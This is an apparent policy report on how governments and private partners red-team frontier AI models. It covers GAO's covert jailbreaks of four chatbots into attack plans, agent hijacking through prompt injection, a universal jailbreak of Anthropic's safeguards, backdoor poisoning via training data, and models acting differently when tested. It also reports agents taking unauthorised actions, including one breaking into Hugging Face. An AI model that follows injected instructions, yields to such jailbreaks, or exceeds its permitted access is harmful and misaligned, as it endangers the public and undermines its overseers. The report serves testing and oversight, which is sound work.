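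Both accounts are partly right. A licensing requirement makes it illegal to release a model without permission, and no American law does that for AI models in general, so OpenAI could have refused. But the government had just taken a competitor's models off the market, and in September a senior official said it was policy for American authorities to test every new frontier model before the British did. A company's lawyers would have treated such a request much like an order. "Licensing in practice" describes that pressure well, but a licensing law would normally also give the company published criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

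In May the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, argued against legislation, saying that voluntary testing was enough and that a regulatory choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". A month later the government found a choke point in export law. The worry about political abuse now seems to be a reason for a statute that limits the power. The July FRONTIER Act, for example, would make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, though officials might still try to restrict one by giving a different reason.

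### The September pact

The administration's main alternative to legislation is a promise by the companies. On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign. The companies promised internal controls over what their models can do, staff with enough authority to stop models from hacking into other systems, outside evaluation, and a board committee to review progress.

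In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Trump said that models are very complex and hard for outsiders to get into, and that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with people who misuse them. But CAISI's evaluations show that outsiders do get into them. And prosecutors can act only after someone has done harm or tried to, whereas a test might have prevented it.

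The pact had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire outside auditors and publish a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) reports that the companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. The White House did not announce any penalty for breaking the pact.

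Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the pact was only "a start". The pact may well produce useful audits, since the companies made their promise publicly and with dates. But it requires the most trust in a company when that company is in the greatest hurry. Around the time of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns months before one of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that those concerns went unheeded, and that executives had pressed for faster testing.

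### Delay and the advantage of size

Opponents of compulsory testing worry most about delay. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation". Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that even June's informal restrictions could hand Chinese developers a victory.

How long a legally required test would take depends largely on staffing. Suppose five developers each release a major model every two months, and a team spends 20 working days testing each one. That makes 30 models and 600 working days a year, enough to keep about three teams busy full time, not counting retests after fixes. A government could afford this, but it would have to hire the teams before the requirement took effect.

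A deadline would protect developers from delays if the government didn't finish testing on time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a plan that would require a CAISI evaluation before release but let the developer go ahead if CAISI ran out of time. It pointed out that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity. If CAISI had too few staff, a deadline would expose the public to models that hadn't been fully tested, while having no deadline would hold up developers' releases. A short extension for models that have already failed part of the test would be a sensible compromise. The institute also thinks that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier developers to cover.

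Testing rules can also help large companies by burdening their smaller rivals, depending largely on whom a bill covers. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill has no exemption for small companies, and it covers anyone who "substantially modifies" a system above the threshold. A start-up that adapted a very large open-weight model for hospitals might have to join the programme, and a fine of $1 million a day would ruin it. The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this by reserving its heaviest duties for companies that have spent at least $10 billion in three years, or about $9 million a day. Those companies could pay its ordinary maximum fine of $1 million a day for each violation for a while.

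The FRONTIER Act's weakness is that a small company could build a dangerous model and still fall below the Act's thresholds. In the July version, the regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, although they would need to fall as training became cheaper.

### Teaching to the test

Once the law requires a test, developers have a reason to prepare for that test and neglect everything else. A model could learn to refuse the questions testers usually ask but still answer them when they are phrased unusually.

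Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say it avoids this because it doesn't write technical standards into law. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that competing specialist verifiers can change their methods as models change. They can, but competition helps only if developers want the most thorough verifier, and a developer that must hire one may prefer the least demanding. Hawley and Blumenthal's approach seems better. Their red teams would have to match or exceed the jailbreaking that the department expected in the real world, and some evaluations would be blind, where feasible, so developers couldn't easily prepare for the attacks. However, two companies may then face tests of different difficulty, which is awkward if one of them fails.

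### Deciding what counts as a pass

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody has settled what a model must do to pass. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested last spring that the government vet new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security. Drug regulators can count how many patients recovered and how many fell ill, but AI testers have no comparable count for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

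The July FRONTIER Act would require a developer to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means the risk that the model helps to cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Suppose the successor to the hypothetical model Heron would bring $10 billion in benefits, and the only danger is an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. The model would pass only if the chance of the attack were below one in a hundred. Experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten about that chance, and red-teaming can't measure it, because it depends on how many people would attempt such an attack as well as on what information they would get from the model.

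Regulators could use narrower standards that testers can check. Under one possible rule, a model would fail if skilled testers could get past its safeguards within a fixed number of hours and obtain weapons-related help that specialists judge hard to find elsewhere. The number of hours would be somewhat arbitrary and might need to change every year. But the government already made such judgements in June, when it decided that one model had to be withdrawn and later that another could be released, and it didn't have to disclose its standard.

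A standard would also help a testing law survive in court. Judges may treat AI models, or at least some of what people make with them, as protected speech, and would probably want Congress to have clearly authorised any approval scheme. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it's unclear whether weights count as speech but that a licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. A company barred from publishing a model would have a much stronger case if the government couldn't say which test the model had failed.

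## What each kind of testing has found

Six exercises since 2024 give some evidence on whether official testers find things that volunteers and watchdogs miss, as supporters of government testing generally assume. Governments ran or supported all six, but only CAISI and UK AISI's continuing work with OpenAI and Anthropic comes close to formal testing, and the rest were one-off events.

| Exercise | Who attacked | What they attacked | What followed |
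|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot, United States, autumn 2024 | Members of the public | Three language models in everyday roles | The best scorers could go on to the CAMLIS event |
| CAMLIS event, United States, October 2024 | About 40 researchers | Systems submitted by four owners | The report never came out |
| Singapore challenge, late 2024 | Participants across nine countries | Language models already in use | The organisers got data for new benchmarks |
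| GAO's covert tests, spring 2026 | Congress's investigators | Four chatbots, through ordinary accounts | A senator planned a hearing, and the companies said they had improved their safeguards |
| CAISI and UK AISI's work with developers | Government researchers | Models and safeguards, some of them unreleased | Anthropic rebuilt its safeguards |
| Gray Swan competition on AI agents | More than 400 contestants | 13 frontier models | CAISI gets the attack data for its own tests |

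### Three public exercises in 2024

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing the Risks and Impacts of AI). The non-profit Humane Intelligence helped to run the pilot online in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice about food, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

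Harmless targets such as spoilers made sense when anyone could join, since the organisers couldn't have given 457 strangers a list of questions about weapons. Getting a film guide to break its rules also takes some of the same skills as getting a chatbot to break more serious ones. However, developers guard dangerous subjects much more heavily, so success with spoilers is little evidence of how the same people would do against those defences.

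Kennedy and colleagues report that the organisers chose red-teamers for a second event from the pilot's 30 highest scorers. The second event took place at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security, in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which retells an investigation by WIRED, says about 40 researchers took part over two days. That figure may include people who weren't chosen from the pilot.

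The targets were Meta's Llama model, a platform for building AI models, a generator of video avatars, and a security system. Their owners had applied to take part, and the red-teamers attacked them through an interface set up for the event. The red-teamers had to produce failures in six categories of risk and judge whether NIST's official list of risks was a useful guide to red-teaming.

According to The Decoder, the testers found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in certain languages other than English. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave guidance for cyberattacks. The testers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to apply.

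The 139 findings are a lot for two days, but the count is hard to interpret. Some may have been small variations on one another, and a leak of personal data matters more than a rude answer. The full report would presumably settle this, but officials withheld it, reportedly for political reasons. Company representatives attended and could have fixed the problems afterward, but outsiders can't tell whether they did.

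The language failures are the most interesting result, because a team that worked only in English would have missed them. But they don't show that official testers were needed, since anyone can download Llama and a volunteer who spoke the right languages could have found the same weakness at home. The government contributed by helping to bring such people together with companies willing to submit their products.

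In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran an exercise focused on language, again with Humane Intelligence. Participants in nine countries, in person and online, looked for cultural bias in the models' answers in nine languages. Institutes in the region helped work out how to test for harms that depend on local context. A slur or stereotype that is obvious in one country may mean nothing to a tester from another, and translating an English benchmark wouldn't reveal it.

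Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise produced data for new benchmarks and identified problems that Singapore's government is now pursuing. They conclude that public red-teaming gives meaningful results and that most countries with an AI industry could do it. Several of them work for the organisations that ran these events, so they aren't neutral judges of the events' success. But they're probably right that a national government can reach a wider range of testers than a developer's own staff.

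### GAO's covert tests

In December 2025, GAO wrote that no generative AI system was immune to misuse. That month it started an audit that tested this claim, at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) describes how investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to help plan attacks in the United States. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about planning a bombing meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two to one about planning an attack on the electrical grid.

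*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the procedure in more detail. The investigators opened individual accounts and posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with free accounts and later paid for three of the services to get higher usage limits. Their opening prompts came from NIST, MITRE and academic studies, and failed on all four chatbots. They then improvised, adapting their requests to each chatbot's answers. They had agreed to stop once a chatbot produced information that looked feasible, or after 24 working hours without it.

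Every chatbot produced a plan in less than 12 hours. The safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing information or suspending accounts, but GAO got past them with what it called common techniques. The chatbots suggested methods and specific targets, and two gave exact dates and times.

GAO then checked whether the plans made sense by consulting a bomb squad commander and an electricity industry specialist, looking for the materials in shops, and visiting some of the targets. The investigators didn't build anything, and they couldn't verify every step. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reports that one plan put roads in the wrong place and another overlooked high walls that would block the view of the targets. Despite these mistakes, GAO judged that a person could probably carry out plans made with the information,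 which is a weaker claim than saying the attack would succeed.

These checks are the main advance on the watchdogs' study of ten chatbots, which measured how willing the chatbots were to help but not whether the help was any good. Charities could also hire a bomb expert to make such checks, but few do. GAO's tests also give some evidence of uplift. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but the chatbots put together in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months. To measure that saving properly, researchers would have to give the same task to one group with a chatbot and another with only a search engine.

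GAO ran one test per chatbot and didn't reveal which company's product had produced which plan, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), so the results can't be used to rank the companies. All four tests succeeded, but a method that worked only half the time would still succeed in all four about once in 16, so the results don't show that the method always works.

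The companies may have noticed something. According to Brinsa, one suspended the covert account after the testing, and two others deleted parts of the conversations the next day. GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safeguards or errors. A suspension could still help the police if the company reported the user, but a real attacker would already have had the plan.

### How the companies replied

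All four companies told GAO that they had improved their models and safeguards since the spring. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, the same answer it gave to the watchdogs. This is reasonable, because GAO tested in the spring, finished its report in October and released it on 18 November, by which time the companies had replaced some of their models. But a company can say this about any test whose results come out after its next release, so the answer would be more convincing if someone had repeated the tests on the new models.

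Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by lying about the purpose of a request. Mascaro reports that the company said it took the finding seriously but couldn't verify it. GAO had left the most sensitive details out of its report to prevent misuse, but gave companies its findings on request. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working diligently on safety with each release.

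OpenAI gave the most informative reply. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is less than 1%, a good result if each answer is graded separately, but GAO still obtained a usable plan. The three bad answers may have been enough, or some of the answers that passed may have contributed, since a plan can consist of pieces that look harmless on their own.

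Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, has promised that one of its first hearings will be about AI risks. So the tests have had a political effect, but they don't require anyone to fix anything, and GAO can't order a company to change its product.

### What CAISI and UK AISI found

Officials who have the developers' cooperation can look for different things. CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* describes what CAISI and UK AISI found during about a year of work with OpenAI and Anthropic, up to 2025.

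CAISI's work with OpenAI turned up two new security flaws that affected the company's AI agents. OpenAI's engineers at first thought the flaws were "useless" to an attacker because of other defences. The researchers then combined them with a known way of hijacking agents and took over another user's agent about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CyberScoop doesn't report how OpenAI fixed the flaws.

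UK AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025, mainly to see whether people could misuse them for biological weapons. OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes of safeguards, models with no safeguards, internal policy guidance, and access to the models that monitor conversations for danger. This is close to the deepest access any outside tester has had, and far more than GAO had through the public accounts it used.

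Anthropic gave both institutes access to Claude at several stages of development and to the classifier that detects jailbreaks. Government researchers found several ways to hijack Claude through material it was reading. They also found a universal jailbreak that standard detection tools missed. Anthropic considered this jailbreak so serious that it rebuilt its whole system of safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw.

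Anthropic's decision to redesign its defences is good evidence that the finding mattered, because it wouldn't have done so for a trivial bug. Public thanks would be weaker evidence, since companies routinely thank their testers. Anthropic also concluded that deeper access helps government red-teamers find more sophisticated weaknesses. It has an interest in saying so, since good relations with governments are useful to it, but it also made the unflattering admission that its earlier safeguards needed replacing.

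These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to reveal, so they may leave out the institutes' failed attacks and any flaws the companies didn't fix. UK AISI's own findings go beyond broken safeguards. They include the 19 unauthorised actions it counted in July 2026, which agents took during its tests. A tester who only asks a chatbot forbidden questions would never see such actions.

### A public contest that officials analysed

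Governments can also learn from informal testers without directing them. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a Gray Swan contest in which more than 400 people tried to hijack AI agents built on 13 frontier models. The agents wrote code, operated computers and used other software tools. CAISI helped design the analysis, and UK AISI and several developers took part in the research.

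The contestants made more than 250,000 attempts and broke every model at least once. With that many attempts, even a robust model would probably fail at some point, so the result doesn't separate robust models from weak ones. If the contestants spread their attempts evenly, each model faced about 19,000, and a model that failed only once in 10,000 attempts would have had about an 85% chance of failing at least once. Even a rare failure matters, though, because a hijacking can do real damage.

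CAISI says that attacks succeeded much more often against some models than others, and that the more capable models weren't always more secure. A company choosing a model to read its email would want to know this and couldn't work it out from the developers' separate test reports.

The researchers also tried the successful attacks on other models. Some worked on many models and in many situations, perhaps because the models share weaknesses in how they follow instructions. Attacks that had beaten a robust model were more likely to work on a weaker one than the other way round. Testers who are short of time could therefore start with the most robust model, then try the attacks that beat it on the others.

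CAISI wants the contest data for its own testing, because fixed tests fall behind attackers who adapt. GAO's experience supports this. Its prewritten prompts failed on all four chatbots, so a benchmark made of those prompts would have given every chatbot a perfect score. The same investigators succeeded within hours once they could respond to the chatbots' answers.

### How the instructions change the result

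Comparing the 139 failures from CAMLIS with GAO's four plans wouldn't show which team was better, because the teams were looking for different things. What testers look for depends heavily on their instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this effect in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*.

Researchers reviewed 228 published exercises and methods, most of them automated. Their instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some never explained what counted as harmful. The researchers then took five sets of real instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, Gray Swan, UK AISI and the Korean university KAIST, and rewrote each for three kinds of harm and three levels of detail, making 45 versions. An AI attacker used each version to write 100 attacks and tried them on five models whose weights are public, for 22,500 attacks in all. Another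 AI model graded the answers. After technical failures, 20,812 results remained.

| What varied in the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Worked examples of the harm | 21.7% with examples, 14.4% without |
| An explicit definition of the harm | 15.1% with a definition, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| How precisely they named the risk | 18.3% for broad, 16.1% for medium, 17.3% for precise |

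Examples made the largest difference in these raw figures, raising the success rate by half. The precision of the instructions had a small effect overall but a large one in some cases. On GLM-5.2, one of the better guarded models, 13.9% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general terms, but only about 5% did when they named a more specific harm, apparently because the model recognised the dangerous subject and refused. Testers who start with the most alarming question may therefore miss a weakness that a more general one would reveal.

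On average, switching from one kind of harm to another changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, almost as much as switching models, which changed them by a factor of about 1.31. Few reported failures may therefore reflect a narrow assignment as much as a safe model. Feffer and colleagues argue that results cannot be interpreted without the instructions given to testers, and want testers to publish at least a description of those instructions.

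The researchers acknowledge that their experiment has limits. All the attackers were AI models, and people might respond differently to the same wording. The examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else those sets had in common might explain their apparent effects. Everything the researchers measured, including the choice of model, explained only about a tenth of the variation in results. The main patterns still held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker, and again with it as the target.

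Formal testing needs a written definition of success, or the graders will disagree, but attackers who received a definition did slightly worse. One explanation is that a formal definition makes the subject more obvious and so triggers refusals. If so, human attackers might not have the problem, because they needn't repeat the definition to the model. A sensible precaution would be to give the definitions to the graders and the examples to the attackers.

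### What a clean result proves

If a team attacks the successor to Heron 300 times and never gets a dangerous answer, the model could still give one as often as about once in a hundred attempts, even if the attempts are independent.

The "rule of three" approximates this limit as 3 divided by n for n attempts. Testers set the chance of a clean run, (1 − p) to the power of n, equal to 5% and solve for p, the success rate per attempt. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

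A success rate of one in a hundred attempts isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

The calculation also overstates what the testing shows, because real attempts are rarely independent. If the team had only ten ideas and reworded each 30 times, the 300 attempts might provide little more evidence than ten would. Ten attempts that all fail only rule out success rates above about 26%. A report that gives the number of attempts but not the number of different approaches can therefore make a model look much safer than the evidence supports.

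Adaptive attackers cause a deeper problem because they don't have a fixed success rate. They read each refusal, work out what triggered it and try something else, so the 301st attempt may be much better than the 300 before it. Once they find an approach that works, they can reuse it or pass it on. In CAISI's work with OpenAI, for example, the two flaws looked useless by themselves, and a team could have tested either one hundreds of times without doing any harm. But they worked about half the time when combined with a known technique.

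For attackers like these, it makes more sense to count whole campaigns than single questions. OpenAI's figure of three bad answers in 325 counts single answers, whereas GAO succeeded in all four of its campaigns. But showing that campaigns rarely succeed takes a long time. Under GAO's rules, a campaign that found nothing would have lasted the full 24 working hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 300 such campaigns without a success to show that fewer than one in a hundred succeeds. That is 7,200 hours, or 900 eight-hour days, for one model and one kind of attacker. AI attackers could run the campaigns faster, but the result would then depend on their skill and instructions.

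After a formal test, testers can report that a team of known skill, with known access, tried a stated number of different approaches for a stated number of hours and didn't get through. They can't reasonably promise a tiny failure rate against skilled people. The result doesn't certify safety, but the next team can try to beat it.

A clean result is also reliable only if the model behaves the same way with testers as with other users. A model might be more cautious if something in a test looked artificial, such as a special interface or a stock question. Covert tests reduce this risk. GAO's investigators, for example, looked like ordinary customers to both the model and the company. Official testers with special access could check for this problem by repeating some of their attacks through public accounts after release. If the model behaved very differently, they would need to find out whether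 the cause was a new filter, a change to the model, or the test itself.

### Access, skill and formality

None of these six exercises gave the same model to both a formal and an informal team, so deciding how much access, skill and formality each contributed to the findings takes some judgement.

Access probably contributed most to the government researchers' findings about Anthropic's defences. They could study the classifier meant to stop them, while an outsider has to guess how it works from refusals. Anthropic also thinks deeper access led to better findings. Access isn't strictly necessary, since Anthropic also pays bounty hunters to find universal jailbreaks without it, but it likely saves a lot of time.

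Skill, not access, explains how government researchers hijacked the OpenAI agent. The company's engineers had more access to the system but thought the flaws were useless, while the researchers saw how an attacker could combine them. Other tests needed different skills. Testers at CAMLIS and in Singapore had to know languages and local customs, and in GAO's tests a bomb squad commander could judge a plan that a layperson couldn't. Governments employ many people with rare skills, but so do universities and security firms, and some of the best testers are hobbyists.

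Official testers seem to have little advantage in finding out whether a public chatbot will help someone plan violence. The watchdogs had much the same kind of access as GAO and had already shown that most of the chatbots they tried would help. GAO's random assignment, stopping rule and expert checks made its result easier to interpret, but a charity with enough money could copy those methods.

Formal arrangements seem to matter most after someone has found a flaw. Anthropic and the two institutes had a continuing relationship, so the company could learn about the jailbreak, rebuild its safeguards and submit the new version for more testing. CAMLIS had government backing, skilled testers and company representatives on site, but no standing arrangement for follow-up, and its 139 findings went into an unpublished report. The better outcome at Anthropic may be due as much to the company's attitude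 as to the arrangement, since its agreements with the institutes didn't require it to fix anything.

A direct comparison wouldn't be hard to design. A developer could give the same unreleased model to an official team and a group of vetted hobbyists, with the same hours, instructions and graders. A third team, as skilled as the official team but limited to an ordinary account, would show how much of the difference came from access. Gray Swan already runs private contests on models without safeguards, so it could hold one on a model while CAISI was testing it, if the developer agreed.

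## How agencies and private partners could share regular testing

No single organisation has everything a thorough test needs. A government biologist may know which step in growing a pathogen is hard, a hobbyist may know how to get a model to explain it, and only the developer can supply an unreleased version without safeguards. Someone has to bring these people together and get their findings to the developer in time to fix any problems. The United States has parts of such a system, but nobody has connected them yet.

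### The TRAINS Taskforce

CAISI brings in other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which it chairs. The taskforce's founding members in November 2024 came from five departments, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

| Department | Who joined | Likely contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce | CAISI | Testing AI models |
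| Defense | The chief digital and AI office, and the NSA | Military capabilities and hacking |
| Energy | The department and ten national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Homeland Security | CISA, among others | Power, water and other critical infrastructure |
| Health and Human Services | The National Institutes of Health (NIH) | Biology |

NIST listed the taskforce's fields but did not assign them to members, so the last column is a rough match based on each agency's usual work. NIST also listed chemical weapons, which do not clearly fall within any founding member's usual work, although some of the national laboratories study them.

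Members lend the taskforce their specialists, equipment and other resources. They work together to develop new tests, assess national security risks and run red-teaming exercises. If CAISI's testers get a worrying answer about enriching uranium, they can ask a national laboratory whether it is correct. The laboratory's staff could also ask the model their own questions on a classified system, so the developer and most of CAISI's staff would not need to see them. The developer deals with one office and hands over one copy of its model.

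By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. NIST didn't name the newcomers or say how much time anyone spends on the work, so the taskforce could have a hundred testers or just ten people on a monthly call. It has outlasted a change of administration, which suggests that officials find it useful. But it depends on borrowed staff, and agencies that are short of people will probably want theirs back.

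President Trump's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. It has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It has asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. TRAINS also covers the first two areas.

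CISA was a founding member of TRAINS and shares responsibility for testing under Executive Order 14409, but it has been missing from public discussions of the White House group. In *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026), experts say that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure. That seems likely, because CISA is the agency those companies already deal with.

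A House bill introduced in July 2026 would set up another programme at the NNSA, for nuclear risks, according to AIP's *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026* (2026). The programme could fit well with TRAINS if the NNSA wrote and graded the nuclear questions while CAISI dealt with the developers. If the NNSA instead asked each developer for a separate copy of its model, the programme would add to the duplication.

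### What agencies test for their own use

Agencies also test AI systems because they, or the organisations they advise, plan to use them. Suppose a water company connects a chatbot to its maintenance records. Even if CAISI found the underlying model safe, a contractor might still be able to use the chatbot to read files he shouldn't see. To find that problem, someone would have to test the water company's own system.

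According to Spring and Bawa, CISA offers penetration tests, in which staff try to break into a system, as well as scans for known flaws and checks of how an organisation has set up its software. Spring and Bawa wrote soon after the taskforce began, when partners had already started asking CISA to test language models, and they expected demand to grow. CISA has since lost a third of its staff. Spring and Bawa also want agencies to treat AI testing as part of ordinary software testing, which would let CISA add it to existing services instead of building separate teams.

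The Defense Department has worked with the company Scale AI since February 2024 on a pilot programme for testing models intended for military use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues that the department still lacked standard, enforceable safety benchmarks and relied too much on its suppliers. The memo proposes that suppliers submit their products for testing before the department awards a contract, and that the department test them again after it starts using them. The department's AI Rapid Capabilities Cell would do the red-teaming, because outside firms are unlikely to know enough about classified threats and the conditions soldiers work in. The memo also proposes adding $10 million to the existing $10 million budget for testing and research.

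The military also needs to test the people who use a system, because testing the AI alone would not reveal their mistakes. In a Pentagon research programme on air combat, expert test pilots could override an AI flying the aircraft. According to the memo, they often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

Neither programme can replace CAISI's tests, since a buyer usually sees a model late and cares mainly about its own use of the model. But buyers notice things that laboratory testers don't. If a penetration test finds a weakness in the model itself, CISA could report it to CAISI, which could check whether other developers' models have it too.

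### Scale AI's research agreement

Scale also has a partnership with CAISI, under a cooperative research and development agreement signed in February 2025. In this kind of agreement, the agency and the company do research together, whereas in an ordinary contract the agency specifies a product and pays the company for it. US law lets the government contribute staff, equipment and laboratory space to the joint work, but not pay its partner. This helps an agency with little money, but the partner must have its own reason to do the work.

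The first product of the agreement was DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that came out on 28 October 2026. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes how the two sides divided the work:

- The government chose chemistry, after Scale asked which area of national security to start with.
- Experts put together 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making them, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed the questions.
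- Scale tried the benchmark on about 30 frontier models.
- The government interprets the results and decides what to do about them, according to Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy.

Fenkell also said that the data is "held out", meaning developers can't train their models on it, but FedScoop doesn't report whether Scale or the government holds it. This matters because Scale works for private companies as well as governments, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. There is no sign that Scale has shared the questions, but the results would be easier to trust if the government kept them and Scale's commercial staff had no access.

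The questions concern ordinary chemistry that someone could use for good or harm, and they don't openly ask for a weapon. On average, the models answered about 50% correctly, and the best model about 67%. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each figure is about four percentage points, so sampling error doesn't explain the gap. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised that models often recognised a question as dual-use and answered it anyway. The models didn't refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

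This can help a red team decide where to attack, but it isn't red-teaming, because nobody adapted the questions to get around a refusal. It also doesn't measure uplift very well. Sehwag wanted to know how much a novice gains from a model, which depends on whether the novice can follow the model's instructions as well as on the model's accuracy.

The first benchmark took about 20 months from the signing of the agreement. Later ones may be quicker, since some of that time was presumably spent working out how to cooperate, and Fenkell thinks Scale "could easily go build this over and over again" in other fields. Still, an agency that discovers a new kind of danger during a 30-day review can't expect a partner to produce a good benchmark for it before the review ends.

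### Partners for routine work

A research agreement works well for developing a test, but it is unreliable for running that test every quarter because either side can lose interest. For routine testing, an agency could pay a firm under contract or use accredited private testers, as some bills before Congress propose.

Under the government's existing FedRAMP programme, outside assessors check the security of a cloud service, and officials then decide whether agencies may use it. The Federation of American Scientists draws on this division of work in proposing that federally funded research centres assess frontier models.

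In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven US systems for enforcing security standards, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a system works less well when any of four parts is weak: the body in charge, the requirements, the checks, or the penalties. They focus on how well developers protect their models from theft and tampering, but the same parts matter for red-teaming.

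Mitch and colleagues describe several options for AI. In the strictest, Congress would set up a regulator, and the government would carry out its own penetration tests of developers. A milder option would extend FedRAMP to AI developers that want federal customers, with periodic audits by outside assessors. They expect the strictest option to provide the most security and impose the highest costs. The government could also offer penetration tests to developers that want them. This would cost the industry little, but the companies that most need testing might be the least likely to request it.

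### Spies for the network, specialists for the model

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) makes the most concrete proposal for sharing the work. Its concern is tampering. An attacker might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger activates. A coding model with a backdoor could write safe software for most customers but insert subtle flaws whenever it detected an American government project.

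Developers can't easily filter out such an attack. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. They then imagine a frontier model trained on 100 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), with a filter that catches 99.9% of the poisoned text. The attacker would need 250,000 documents instead of 250, but these would still make up only about 0.0003% of the training data.

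Their proposed exercise, modelled partly on Eligible Receiver 97, a Pentagon exercise from 1997, divides the attack between two kinds of team.

Teams from the intelligence agencies would try to break into the developer's stores of training data, its computer clusters and the systems that its engineers use to build models. These teams know how foreign spies operate, but few of them know much about machine learning.

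Specialist firms would then try to corrupt a model, assuming that an attacker had already got in. Banerjee and Aarne suggest Gray Swan, Palisade Research and Trail of Bits. The firms would use isolated computers with a copy of the training process, because damaging a real training run could cost the developer millions of dollars. They would start with full access and full knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages one at a time in later rounds, to find the weakest defences that still stop them.

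The programme would grow over three years:

1. In the first year, one or two major developers would volunteer for a pilot.
2. In the second, two or three more could join.
3. By the third, participation "could become mandatory" for developers with federal contracts above a certain value, or for those the government designates as critical infrastructure.

This is a sensible way to start. By the end of the second year, three to five companies would be taking part, which could be nearly all the American developers of frontier models. The requirement in year three might therefore bring in few new companies, and would mainly stop existing participants from leaving after an embarrassing result. A developer without federal business could still stay out, unless the government designated it as critical infrastructure.

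Splitting the exercise makes it much easier to staff, but testers could miss attacks that depend on both halves. CAISI's researchers, for example, hijacked an OpenAI agent by combining flaws that had looked useless. Similarly, spies might gain access to a minor database and not realise that a machine learning specialist could use it to poison a model. To reduce this problem, the organisers could run at least one round in which the specialists get exactly the access that the first team gained.

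Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that test computers don't fully match the real ones. They also aren't sure how to red-team attacks on the earliest stage of training, because later training might remove the poison. Finding out would mean training a model almost from scratch.

Trust is another difficulty, because a developer would be letting an intelligence agency learn how to get into its network, and the agency might want to use that knowledge later. The agreement would need to specify what the agency may keep, and someone outside the agency would have to check that it complied.

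The programme wouldn't replace tests of what a model can do, because Heron's successor could resist every attempt at tampering and still explain how to grow a pathogen. But a developer builds many models on the same network, so the intelligence teams wouldn't need to repeat their work for each release, and testing once a year might be enough.

### Nuclear plants, banks and the military

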